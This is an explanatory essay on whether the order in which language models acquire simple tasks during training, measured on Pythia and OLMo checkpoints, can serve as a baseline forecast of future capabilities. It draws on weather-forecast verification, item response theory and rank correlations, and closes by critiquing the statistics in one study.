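# Emergence order in language models as a baseline for forecasting capabilities

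## What an emergence order is and what a baseline forecast is

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It gains its abilities at different points in training. Early on, a model may be able to repeat a word or put it in capitals but still fail at three-digit addition. With more training it may learn to add as well, though a model that is too small may never do so. A model's emergence order is the ranking of a set of tasks by the point at which the model first manages each one.

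The order is interesting because it might carry over from one model to the next. Suppose several models learned to translate single words before they learned multi-step arithmetic. Someone who sees that a new model in training can now translate could guess that it will learn the arithmetic later. They could make that guess without a theory of how the model works or any look at its internals. Forecasters call a simple forecast like this a baseline, and any better method has to beat it. The most direct evidence on shared orders comes from simple tasks and from open models of up to about 13 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020, so these findings may not hold for the largest systems.

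### Pretraining, checkpoints and seeds

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight or parameter. Before training, the weights are random numbers and the output is gibberish. In pretraining, developers cut a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and run it through the network. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error, the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, so it is about 0.7 if the probability was 50% and about 2.3 if it was 10%. This procedure doesn't directly train the network to do addition or translation. When a network gets better at them, it does so because they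 help it predict text.

The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models for scientific study in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). Each training step used 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens in total, after which the algorithm updated the weights. A run lasted 143,000 steps, or roughly 300 billion tokens. Leading commercial models take far more computation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), their pretraining occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

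Pretraining yields a base model. Developers then put it through post-training, which includes further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. "Training stage" can therefore mean a point within pretraining or one of these successive phases. The difference matters for forecasting because, according to the same report, capability gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. An order measured during pretraining covers a phase that now contributes a smaller share of the gains than it used to.

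During training, developers can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which researchers can later load and test as though training had stopped there. The Pythia team saved 154 checkpoints for each model: one before training began, ten at steps doubling from 1 to 512, and then one every thousand steps. To test a checkpoint on a task, researchers typically give it prompts that each contain a few solved examples and an unsolved one, and count how often it completes the unsolved one correctly. The weights do not change during the test.

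Every training run also has a seed, a number that fixes the model's random starting weights and often the order of the training text. Two runs with the same design and training text but different seeds produce different models, and some of their abilities differ noticeably. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses ten Pythia runs at each of five small sizes, with runs of the same size differing only in their random starting weights. Its results indicate that some capabilities emerge at random points in training.

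### Two ways to line up capabilities

Researchers can build an emergence order by testing a family of finished models of different sizes on the same tasks and noting the smallest model that succeeds at each task. They can also test successive checkpoints of a single model and note the earliest one that succeeds at each task. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares studying a finished model to anatomy and following a model through training to embryology.

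The two methods use different horizontal axes. For checkpoints, the axis is the number of training tokens or steps so far. For finished models, it is scale, measured in parameters, training tokens or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). These usually rise together, but not always, so which of two models counts as larger can depend on the measure. For example, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that DeepMind's Chinchilla model has a quarter of the parameters of its Gopher model but took a similar amount of compute to train.

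Both methods are also coarse. If a company releases a model in four sizes, all the tasks that only the largest can do are tied. In the survey by Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 first manages three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters. It first manages four- and five-digit sums, a broad set of exam questions and a test about directions in a small grid world at 175 billion, so these tie. Checkpoints give finer steps, but tasks that arrive between the same two checkpoints still tie. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 91 simple tasks at about 20 checkpoints per model, on models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

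The Pythia suite allows comparisons by both model size and training progress, because all its models were trained on the same text in the same sequence. A difference between the 70-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter models therefore cannot come from the training data. The order in which capabilities emerge with size may differ from the order in which they emerge during training, but many arguments in this field treat them as the same without checking.

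### Emergence without a jump

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and said that one cannot predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. On their graphs, accuracy stays near the level of random guessing over a long range of scale and then climbs steeply. Other researchers have since disputed how much of the steepness comes from how the tests are scored.

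An emergence order needs only a first time for each task, meaning the first model or checkpoint that passes an agreed accuracy threshold, whether accuracy rises steeply or smoothly. For example, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. This could be described as a leap or as a climb with few measurements. With a threshold of 5%, the ability emerges at 13 billion parameters, and with a threshold of 50%, it emerges at 175 billion. The choice of threshold matters, but neither choice requires anyone to settle whether the curve has a break in it. Liu and colleagues are also interested in the relative ordering of the tasks, however sharp or gradual each rise is.

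Krakauer and colleagues go further and object to the word "emergence" itself. They argue that in physics and biology it means a system has reorganised so that a new, more compact description fits it, whether or not the change is abrupt. By that standard, a rise in a test score is only learning. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to an emergence order, which is not a claim about reorganisation inside the network.

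Forecasting from an emergence order does not contradict Wei and colleagues' claim of unpredictability. They had in mind a forecaster who looks at one task, sees small models at chance level, and extends the flat line. A forecaster with an emergence order instead looks at when earlier models learned that task relative to others. If addition came soon after some other skill in five earlier models, and the new model has just picked up that skill, the forecaster can predict that addition will come soon even though the new model still performs at chance on it. This works only if some earlier model has learned the task.

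### Which task, when, and whether at all

A capability forecast may predict which task a model will learn next, when it will learn a given task, or whether it will learn that task at all. An emergence order can be used to predict only which task comes next, and that prediction can be wrong.

Some of the figures that Wei and colleagues collected show why the rest is out of reach.

| Task | Model | First success at | Training compute (operations) |
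|---|---|---|---|
| Short arithmetic (mainly three-digit sums) | GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters | 2 × 10²² |
| Short arithmetic (mainly three-digit sums) | LaMDA | 68 billion parameters | 10²³ |
| Exam questions (MMLU), 26 topics | Gopher | 280 billion parameters | 5 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions (MMLU), 30 topics | Chinchilla | 70 billion parameters | 5 × 10²³ |
| Same word, same meaning? (Word in Context) | GPT-3 | no success up to 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ at the largest size |
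| Same word, same meaning? (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

LaMDA, a Google model, needed about five times as many parameters and five times as much compute as GPT-3 to learn arithmetic. Even if the two models had learned every other task in the same order, a forecaster who knew GPT-3's order perfectly would still have predicted the date for LaMDA far too early. Wei and colleagues warn that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed and may fall with, for example, better training data.

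An emergence order does not record when tasks emerge. Suppose tasks A, B and C emerge after 10, 20 and 30 billion tokens in one model and after 100, 150 and 900 billion in another. Both models have the order A, B, C, and any other change in timing that keeps the tasks in sequence would also leave the order unchanged. Meteorologists make a similar distinction when they evaluate forecasts. The online guide *Forecast verification* distinguishes association, which a correlation measures, from accuracy, which is how close the forecast is to the outcome. A forecaster who predicts 10, 20 and 30 for outcomes of 100, 200 and 300 has perfect association but is too low by a factor of ten every time.

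The training step at which a capability emerges can vary even between runs that differ only in their random seed. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 such runs of a two-layer model on an artificial language. The ability to continue a sequence that had already occurred in the text emerged between step 5,650 and step 7,400, depending on the run. The exact spread is weak evidence about larger models, because this is a preprint by a single independent author and the models are tiny (the largest Pythia model has 36 layers).

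Forecasting whether models will ever learn a task is harder still. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause and suggested a different design. Then PaLM, a Google model of the same general type but with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance. Until then, the scores of smaller models could not show whether a larger one would succeed. Wei and colleagues still listed dozens of other tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than guessing.

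Statisticians would call such tasks censored, because observation stopped before the event and its time is unknown. Liu and colleagues put them all in a shared last place, as if each had emerged just after the end of the run (at 1,001 billion tokens for a run of 1,000 billion). This convention is reasonable for comparing rankings, but it would be misleading as a forecast, because it ranks a task that needed a few more weeks of training level with one that the model would never learn. An order from a more capable model can separate the two tasks, but it cannot show how far down the list the weaker model will get before its training ends.

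### Why a forecast needs a baseline

The simplest weather forecast is that tomorrow will be like today. Anyone can make it, and it does well in settled weather. Meteorologists call it a persistence forecast and often use it as a standard of comparison, especially over very short periods (Glossary of Meteorology, *persistence forecast*). Two other common baselines are a random guess and the historical average, which meteorologists call climatology (for example, the usual rainfall for the time of year).

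A success rate means little without a baseline. *Forecast verification* contains a made-up year of daily rain forecasts in which 304 out of 365, or 83%, are right. But rain fell on only 105 days of that year, so somebody who predicted a dry day every morning would have been right 260 times, or 71%. The forecaster deserves credit only for the difference. The World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research therefore defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. This comparison corrects for the fact that some weather is easier to forecast than other weather.

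The choice of reference can make a forecast look better than it is. Mittermaier's *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill* (2007) showed that the same weather forecasting system looks better against a random forecast than against persistence, which assumes no change. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* reports general agreement among specialists that the reference should be whichever naive method does best. Naive methods can be hard to beat. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites a 2014 finding by Morlidge that, across several businesses, half of the forecasts were no better than assuming no change.

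These baselines also apply to language models. A persistence forecast predicts that a model will be able to do at the next checkpoint exactly what it can do now. With 20 checkpoints there are 19 gaps between them, and a task can emerge for the first time in at most one. A forecaster who always predicts that the task won't emerge in the next gap is therefore right in at least 18 cases out of 19, but misses every emergence. A random guess at the next task is right one time in ten when ten tasks remain. The record of earlier models serves as the historical average, so a task that came fifth in most earlier runs is forecast to come fifth again. An emergence order is therefore a sort of climatology without dates. It is useful if it predicts the next task better than random guessing, and a more elaborate method is useful only if it beats the order.

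Work on language models has often skipped this comparison. Howe complains that earlier researchers published early-warning signs of new capabilities without scoring them as forecasts, and calls the result "weather lore, not weather forecasting". The baseline in his own paper is a published formula that predicts from the training settings when the copying ability will form. His 30 runs have identical settings, so the formula makes the same prediction for all of them and cannot tell an early run from a late one. But a single prediction halfway between the earliest and latest runs would have been within 900 steps of every run, so forecasts for individual runs need to improve on that.

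A last condition comes from general forecasting research. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) recommends that a method ideally be tested in the situations where it will be used, and against reasonable alternatives. This is demanding for emergence orders. Showing that an order predicts well among open base models on word puzzles and short sums doesn't test whether it can tell a developer what a much larger model will do after months of reinforcement learning.

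## Measuring the order in one model and comparing it with another

To use earlier models as a baseline, a researcher has to reduce each task's learning curve to one number, the emergence point, and then compare the order of those points between models. Some choices in this process change which task comes first, and others make two models look more alike than they are.

### From learning curve to emergence point

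Liu and colleagues score by exact match, which gives a point only if the answer is identical to the target. In one of their tasks, the model has to turn "run" into its capitalised -ing form, "RUNNING", and "RUNNIN" earns nothing. Multiple-choice tests are often just as strict, giving a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option.

Softer metrics give partial credit. Token edit distance is the smallest number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and that option's true value (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

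A score also has to be compared with what guessing would earn. Guessing earns 25% on a four-option test, 50% on a true-or-false test and practically nothing when the model has to translate a word, so the same threshold can be hard to reach on one task and easy on another. Liu and colleagues' suite includes three logic tasks, each with 12 questions and two possible answers. A model that has learned to reply "True" or "False" but picks between them at random will get at least seven of the 12 right 39% of the time, which is enough to pass a 50% threshold. It will get the ten it needs to reach 80% only 2% of the time.

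Liu and colleagues' main threshold, 80% accuracy, is above chance for every task. The 50% threshold they also try equals chance for these three tasks, although they say all their absolute thresholds are above chance. One remedy is to rescale accuracy as (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance), so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to 75% accuracy on a true-or-false test and 62.5% on a test with four options.

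The threshold can be absolute or relative. With an absolute threshold, the emergence point is the first checkpoint at which accuracy exceeds a fixed level, such as 80%. With a relative threshold, it is the first checkpoint at which accuracy reaches a set fraction of the model's best accuracy on the task. A weak model whose translation accuracy never gets above 10% passes a relative threshold of 80% when it reaches 8%, although it can't translate usefully. Liu and colleagues suggest that such cases are why models agree much less on the order under relative thresholds. Forecasters also can't apply a relative threshold while a model is still training, because its best accuracy isn't known until the run ends.

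Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely anyone can tell when a model learned a task. Liu and colleagues used about 20 checkpoints per model, covering at most the first trillion tokens. They describe the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, though 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion would be 50 billion apart. Tasks that a model learns before its first checkpoint tie for first in the order.

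Accuracy also varies from one checkpoint to the next. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation over the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. Benchmarks with more variation between checkpoints also tended to have more variation between runs with different seeds.

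Small tests wobble much more than this, and the tests in Liu and colleagues' suite range from five questions to 1,000. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a ten-question test is stuck at 60%. It will get eight or more right by luck 17% of the time. Over ten checkpoints, the chance of at least one lucky pass is 84%, so a researcher who writes down the first pass would probably record an emergence that never happened. If the rule demands three passes in a row, the chance drops to about 3%. (These figures assume that luck at one checkpoint is independent of luck at the next. In practice, researchers usually reuse the same questions, so the difference between the two rules is smaller.)

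Liu and colleagues tried the three-in-a-row rule as a check on their main results. The rule's drawback is that it counts a task as not having emerged if the task first passes at either of the last two checkpoints, because three passes in a row are then impossible. Heineman and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints, which consistently reduced noise in their experiments.

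Within a single training run, the choice of horizontal axis does not change the order in which tasks emerge, because tokens, steps and compute all rise together. Loss gives the same order as long as it keeps falling. The choice matters when the data points are finished models, since two models such as Gopher and Chinchilla can be far apart in parameters but close in compute.

A third option is to order models by their loss, which measures how well they predict text, instead of by their size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that accuracy on MMLU's exam questions and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, starts to rise once the pretraining loss falls below a certain value. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the researchers behind this result proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with lower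 loss have and models with higher loss lack. Wei and colleagues made a similar plot using perplexity, the exponential of the loss, measured on Wikipedia text. Such comparisons are fair only if all the models predict the same text and the researchers adjust for differences in tokenization.

The point at which a training run stops partly determines which tasks are censored and so share last place. Liu and colleagues' Pythia models stopped at 300 billion tokens, while the OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, have checkpoints up to a trillion. A task that both would learn at 500 billion tokens is censored in Pythia but has a measured emergence point in OLMo.

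### How much of the jump comes from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the metric can produce the flat-then-steep curves that Wei and colleagues collected even if the model improves smoothly. Suppose the loss per token follows the power law (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. If an answer is L tokens long and every token must be right, the model's accuracy is roughly that probability raised to the power L.

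For a five-token answer, raising the probability per token from 50% to 70% lifts accuracy from 3% to 17%, and raising it from 70% to 90% lifts accuracy to 59%. The probability per token rises by the same amount each time, but the second step looks like a breakthrough on a graph of accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the calculation falsely assumes the tokens are independent, but they find that it matches the published curves reasonably well.

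They add that small tests and sparse data make the jump look sharper. A model that gets 3% of answers right will score zero on a 20-question test more often than not, and so look unable to do the task. And if a company releases only a few large models, there may be no data points where the curve climbs.

To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact accuracy, performance on longer answers jumped as the models got larger, but it improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by token edit distance. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models were above chance. On BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the abilities that Wei labelled emergent appeared under two metrics, exact match and the all-or-nothing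 multiple-choice score. The jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score.

They also deliberately produced a jump in the measured performance of a network that compresses and reconstructs small images. Its average error fell smoothly as the network grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply.

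Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress, and that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in small models even where accuracy stayed near chance. They doubted that this was the full explanation, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to produce a long answer. The LaMDA result is a reasonable reply, since scoring the chosen option as simply right or wrong also imposes a threshold. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* tried the Brier score and the probability of the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval, and the tipping point remained under both.

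The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other exceptions, including modular arithmetic and translation from the phonetic alphabet, which it says still show discontinuities under continuous metrics. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total rise in performance by the typical size of a step. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, below the cutoff, though most people would call the last step a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that results from small addition models trained with different seeds still fell into separate clusters under a continuous metric.

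Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities come from the analysis, not that language models cannot have any. That seems right and is compatible with the objections, since the choice of metric explains some jumps but not others.

An emergence order needs only the point at which each task passes its threshold, so it can be built either way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a score z = a log s + b rises smoothly with scale s and passes a cutoff τ at log s = (τ − b)/a.

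The metric changes which tasks pass first. In Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, accuracy reaches a threshold θ when N = c × (L/(−ln θ))^(1/|α|), where N is the number of parameters, L is the answer length in tokens, and c and α are constants. If α is −0.5 (a value chosen for illustration), a five-token answer needs 25 times as many parameters as a one-token answer to reach the same threshold, even though the model is equally good at each token. An order measured by exact match therefore mixes how hard a task is with how long its answers are. A forecaster can still use this order if the next model faces the same questions and scoring, but the mixing is a problem if someone takes the order as evidence about which skills are fundamental.

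A softer metric would not always be more useful, either. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* gives the example of an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are similar because they need a long chain of steps and one mistake ruins the result. The post adds that people often don't know how to break such a task into smoothly improving parts until a model has solved it. A forecaster using an emergence order needs only a record of when earlier models succeeded at the whole task.

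### When learning curves cross

An artificial example shows how the threshold can reverse an order. Suppose accuracy follows an S-shaped curve,

accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−a(x − b))),

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training tokens in billions, so x = 2 means 100 billion tokens. The number b is the point at which accuracy reaches 50%, and a sets how steeply it rises. Task A has a = 4 and b = 2.0. Task B has a = 1.5 and b = 1.8, so the model starts to learn it earlier but improves slowly. Solving for x shows that a task reaches a threshold θ at x = b + ln(θ/(1 − θ))/a. The emergence points, in billions of tokens, are:

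| Threshold | Task A | Task B | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45 | 7.5 | B |
| 50% | 100 | 63 | B |
| 80% | 222 | 530 | A |
| 90% | 354 | 1,840 | A |
| 80% of best accuracy, run of 300 billion tokens | 161 | 108 | B |
| 80% of best accuracy, run of 1,000 billion tokens | 211 | 210 | practically tied |

The two curves cross at x = (4 × 2.0 − 1.5 × 1.8)/(4 − 1.5) = 2.12, or 132 billion tokens, where accuracy on both tasks is 62%. B comes first under any absolute threshold below 62%, and A comes first under any threshold above it. Both orders are correct, because the model is better at B before 132 billion tokens and better at A after that.

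With the relative thresholds in the table, task B's emergence point moves from 108 to 210 billion tokens when the run is longer, even though the curve up to 300 billion tokens is the same. With an absolute threshold of 80%, the length of the run affects only whether B emerges at all, and a run of 300 billion tokens ends before it does. Checkpoint spacing also affects the recorded order. With checkpoints every 50 billion tokens and a threshold of 50%, both tasks would first pass at 100 billion, and the researcher would record a tie.

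More generally, suppose that accuracy on both tasks rises steadily. If accuracy on one task is always higher, that task reaches every threshold first. If the curves cross, the order depends on the threshold. The task that is ahead before the crossing is first at thresholds that lie between the curves at that stage, and the other task is first at thresholds that lie between them after the crossing.

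Steepness also affects how far a measurement error shifts the emergence point. If a test underestimates accuracy by five points, task A appears to reach 50% at about 112 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and task B at 86 billion instead of 63 billion. The steep rises that made emergent abilities controversial are therefore useful here because they make the emergence point easier to locate. Tasks that improve slowly have the least reliable places in the order.

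### The same problem in test theory

Psychologists have studied this problem in people for decades. Item response theory describes each test question, or item, by a curve giving the probability of a correct answer at each level of ability. Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, trace one of its ideas to Walker, who proposed in 1931 that anyone who can answer a harder question should also be able to answer easier ones on the same topic. In the 1940s, Guttman turned this into a strict model in which a person passes every item below their ability and fails every item above it. An emergence order makes the same simplification by treating each task as either learned or not. Sijtsma and Junker note that real answers usually deviate from Guttman's model, so later models use probabilities.

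The best-known of these is the Rasch model, which gives the probability of a correct answer as 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))). This is the curve from the example above, with the same steepness for every item. For a language model, the items are tasks, the test-takers are checkpoints, and ability is x. Because the curves have the same shape and differ only in horizontal position, they never cross. The two-parameter model lets each item have its own steepness, as tasks A and B do.

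Psychometricians say that a test has invariant item ordering if any item that is harder than another for one person is harder for everybody. *A One-Parameter Diagnostic Classification Model with Familiar Measurement Properties* (2023) explains that in the Rasch model, this means the items' response curves do not cross. *Do items order?* (2020) criticises both standard models, the Rasch model for assuming that items always have a common order and the two-parameter model for assuming that they never do. The paper develops models that use the data to assess whether items have a common order.

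Requiring that two curves never cross is often too strict. Any two S-curves of different steepness cross somewhere, but perhaps far from any threshold a researcher would use. For example, the curve for a task C with a = 3 and b = 2.5 crosses task A's curve at about 3 billion tokens, where the model gets 0.25% of answers right on both tasks. A comes first at every threshold above 0.25%.

Nonparametric methods, which don't assume a particular shape for the curves, separate the two assumptions. *A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Last Series* explains that the psychometrician Mokken defined one model in which the chance of success only has to rise with ability and a stricter one in which the curves also must not intersect. The distinction matters for learning curves because steady improvement on every task doesn't guarantee a stable order. *Investigating an invariant item ordering for polytomously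 scored items* (2010) offers a method for checking whether curves intersect in real test data. A similar check on learning curves could show which pairs of tasks are ones whose order depends on the threshold.

IOPS's *Models and methods for invariant item ordering*, a summary of a PhD project, lists several uses for items with a common order of difficulty, including research on developmental theories and rules for when to start and stop a test. A stopping rule saves time by ending the test after several failures in a row, on the assumption that the person would fail the harder items too. Forecasting from an emergence order relies on much the same reasoning.

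The analogy is looser when comparing models, so whether two models share an order needs to be measured separately. A Rasch-style order within one model means only that the ranking of tasks stays the same throughout training. A second model might also have curves that never cross and still learn the tasks in a different sequence. Item response theory usually assumes that a single underlying ability accounts for the answers, but a model trained mostly on code and one trained mostly on prose may differ in more than how much they have learned.

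### Comparing two orders

The usual way to compare two rankings is a rank correlation, most often Spearman's or Kendall's. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks obtained by ranking the tasks by emergence point in each model, with tied tasks given the average of the places they share. Without ties, it simplifies to 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's two ranks.

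Each pair of tasks comes either in the same order in both models or in opposite orders. Kendall's coefficient is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs agree. Heineman and colleagues use the percentage of agreeing pairs directly to check whether small models rank training datasets in the same way as large ones.

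Spearman's coefficient can be very high even when one model's order is a mediocre guide to which task another model will learn next. Suppose an earlier model learned ten tasks in the order 1 to 10, and a new model learns them in the order 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, 10, 9. Each task is one place out, so the squared rank differences sum to 10 and Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 60/990 = 0.94. Kendall's is lower, at 0.78, because 40 of the 45 pairs of tasks are in the same order in both models and five are not.

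Suppose a forecaster always predicts that the next task will be the earliest one on the old list that the new model hasn't learned yet. The forecaster predicts task 1, but the model learns task 2. The forecaster predicts 1 again and is right. The forecaster then predicts 3, the model learns 4, and the pattern continues. The forecast is right five times out of ten, including the last time, when only one task is left. Random guesses among the remaining tasks would be right 2.9 times on average, so the old order helps, but much less than you would expect from a correlation of 0.94. The same list is accurate enough for someone who only wants to know roughly when in the sequence a task will arrive, since no task is more than one place out.

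Censored tasks cause a worse distortion. Suppose that five of the ten tasks never emerge in either model, and the other five emerge in exactly opposite orders. If the researcher ties the five censored tasks for last place, each gets rank 8, the average of 6 to 10, and Spearman's coefficient is 0.72, which looks like agreement. (The shortcut formula, which is not valid with ties, would give 0.76.) But the coefficient for the five tasks that both models learned is −1, so a forecaster who used one model's order to predict the other's would get those five backwards.

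The high figure comes from the gap between the tasks that emerged and those that didn't. Of the 45 pairs of tasks, 25 match a task that both models learned with one that neither learned, and the models agree on the order of all 25. Another ten pairs consist of two learned tasks, and the models disagree on the order of all ten. In the last ten pairs, neither task emerged, so the order is unknown. Kendall's coefficient is 0.33 if the unknown pairs stay in the total, or 0.43 in the common version that corrects for ties. These lower values are less misleading, but they still don't show that the models disagree on every pair of learned tasks.

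This could affect real studies. In Liu and colleagues' suite, 12 of the 91 composite tasks ask for a word spelled backwards, and they note that accuracy on tasks built on reversal usually stayed at zero throughout training. If two models never learned those 12 tasks and learned the other 79 in unrelated orders, the expected Spearman correlation across all 91 tasks would be about 0.34 rather than 0. The correlations that Liu and colleagues report are mostly far higher, so shared failures on these 12 tasks cannot fully explain them, but part of the agreement may well come from tasks that neither model learned.

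Dropping every censored task would remove the distortion, but it would also hide real disagreements in which one model learned a task and the other never did. A better practice is to report the correlation over all tasks and the correlation over the tasks that emerged in both models, along with the number of censored tasks in each model.

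## Evidence from training runs: do different models learn tasks in the same order?

Some of the early evidence for a shared learning order comes from image classifiers. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained many neural networks on the same collections of labelled pictures and found that they learned to classify individual pictures in a similar order. Agreement was strongest between networks of the same design. Networks of different designs also learned the same pictures first, and the more powerful one could then learn others. The shared order disappeared on some artificial datasets.

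In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2022) also found that language models with different starting weights, architectures and training text acquired grammatical phenomena in a similar order, even though some ended up much better than others. Progress was close to one-dimensional, meaning that a model's overall grammar score was enough to predict which phenomena it had already learned. This is ideal for forecasting, but grammar is a narrow subject. Liu and colleagues looked for a shared order across a much more varied set of skills.

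### The implicit curriculum

In machine learning, a curriculum is a deliberate ordering of training material from easy to hard. Ordinary pretraining doesn't have one, but Liu and colleagues propose that models still acquire skills in a stable order, as if following an implicit curriculum. They hypothesize that composite tasks emerge no earlier than the simpler tasks they are built from, that different models learn tasks in a similar order, and that tasks the network represents similarly have similar learning curves.

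Liu and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. The simple tasks include copying a string of random letters, turning "child" into "children", naming a country's currency, translating single words between English and French or Spanish, and saying who received the apples in a one-sentence story. Some, such as finding a word hidden in a row of letters, come from a kit of psychological tests that the Educational Testing Service published in 1976. The composite tasks chain simple operations, such as translating "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards to get "olleh". The researchers kept the tasks simple enough that a model with a billion parameters could eventually do them, so the results provide little evidence about the order in which models learn hard tasks.

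The models come from four families. Three are OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and another is the newer OLMo-3 with 7 billion. Amber and Crystal, also with 7 billion parameters each, come from the LLM360 project, which trained Amber mostly on ordinary prose and Crystal on a mixture with a lot of code. The rest are Pythia models, the smallest with 410 million parameters. Liu and colleagues left out smaller ones because they performed too poorly.

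Copying emerges first, and simple coreference, such as working out that "she" refers to Alice, also comes early in every model. Changing letters to upper or lower case comes next, followed by plurals and -ing forms, then translation and other tasks that depend on knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic, harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks come last. Logic tasks tend to come before those that need knowledge of the world, but the position of the three true-or-false logic tasks is uncertain. A model that guesses would have about a one-in-three chance of reaching 80% on one of them at least once in 20 checkpoints, if its results at each checkpoint were independent.

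With the main threshold of 80% accuracy, the average Spearman correlation between two models' task orders is 0.81. The 45 correlations range from 0.64, between OLMo-2 13B and Pythia 410M, to 0.93. Assuming bell-shaped data and few ties, a correlation of 0.81 means that two models agree on which of two tasks comes first about four times out of five.

Liu and colleagues stress that all 45 correlations are statistically significant. This rules out only that the orders are unrelated, and few people would expect unrelated orders in a suite that runs from copying letters to three-step arithmetic. The correlations are also not independent, since they come from only ten models and each model appears in nine of them.

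### Size matters more than family

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the agreement holds across model families. Different averages of the correlations in their table support this, but also show that agreement depends on model size.

| Pairs of models | Number of pairs | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10 | 0.82 |
| Different families | 35 | 0.81 |
| Both under 2 billion parameters | 3 | 0.88 |
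| Both 7 billion parameters or more | 15 | 0.88 |
| One under 2 billion, one 7 billion or more | 18 | 0.75 |

(The last three rows leave out Pythia 2.8B, which falls between the two groups.)

Knowing that two models come from the same family barely helps predict how well their task orders agree. OLMo-2 1B agrees much better with Pythia 1.4B (0.92), which a different organisation trained on different text, than with OLMo-2 13B (0.72). Training text also seems to matter less than one might expect. Amber and Crystal agree at 0.87 despite very different training data, and Crystal agrees even better with the two OLMo models of its own size (0.92 for both).

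Forecasters will usually want to use the order from smaller, older models to predict what a larger one will learn, so the most relevant figure for them is nearer 0.75 than 0.81. The largest model in the comparison has only 13 billion parameters, and these data don't show how quickly agreement would fall if the size gap were a hundredfold or more.

### Inconsistencies in the paper

The paper is sometimes inconsistent about which models and tasks it covers. Liu and colleagues say they tracked nine models, but their main table of correlations contains ten. The extra model, Pythia 2.8B, is missing from their list of models and from the checks with other thresholds, so those checks cover 36 pairs of models instead of 45. This makes little difference, since the average correlation in the main table is 0.82 without Pythia 2.8B.

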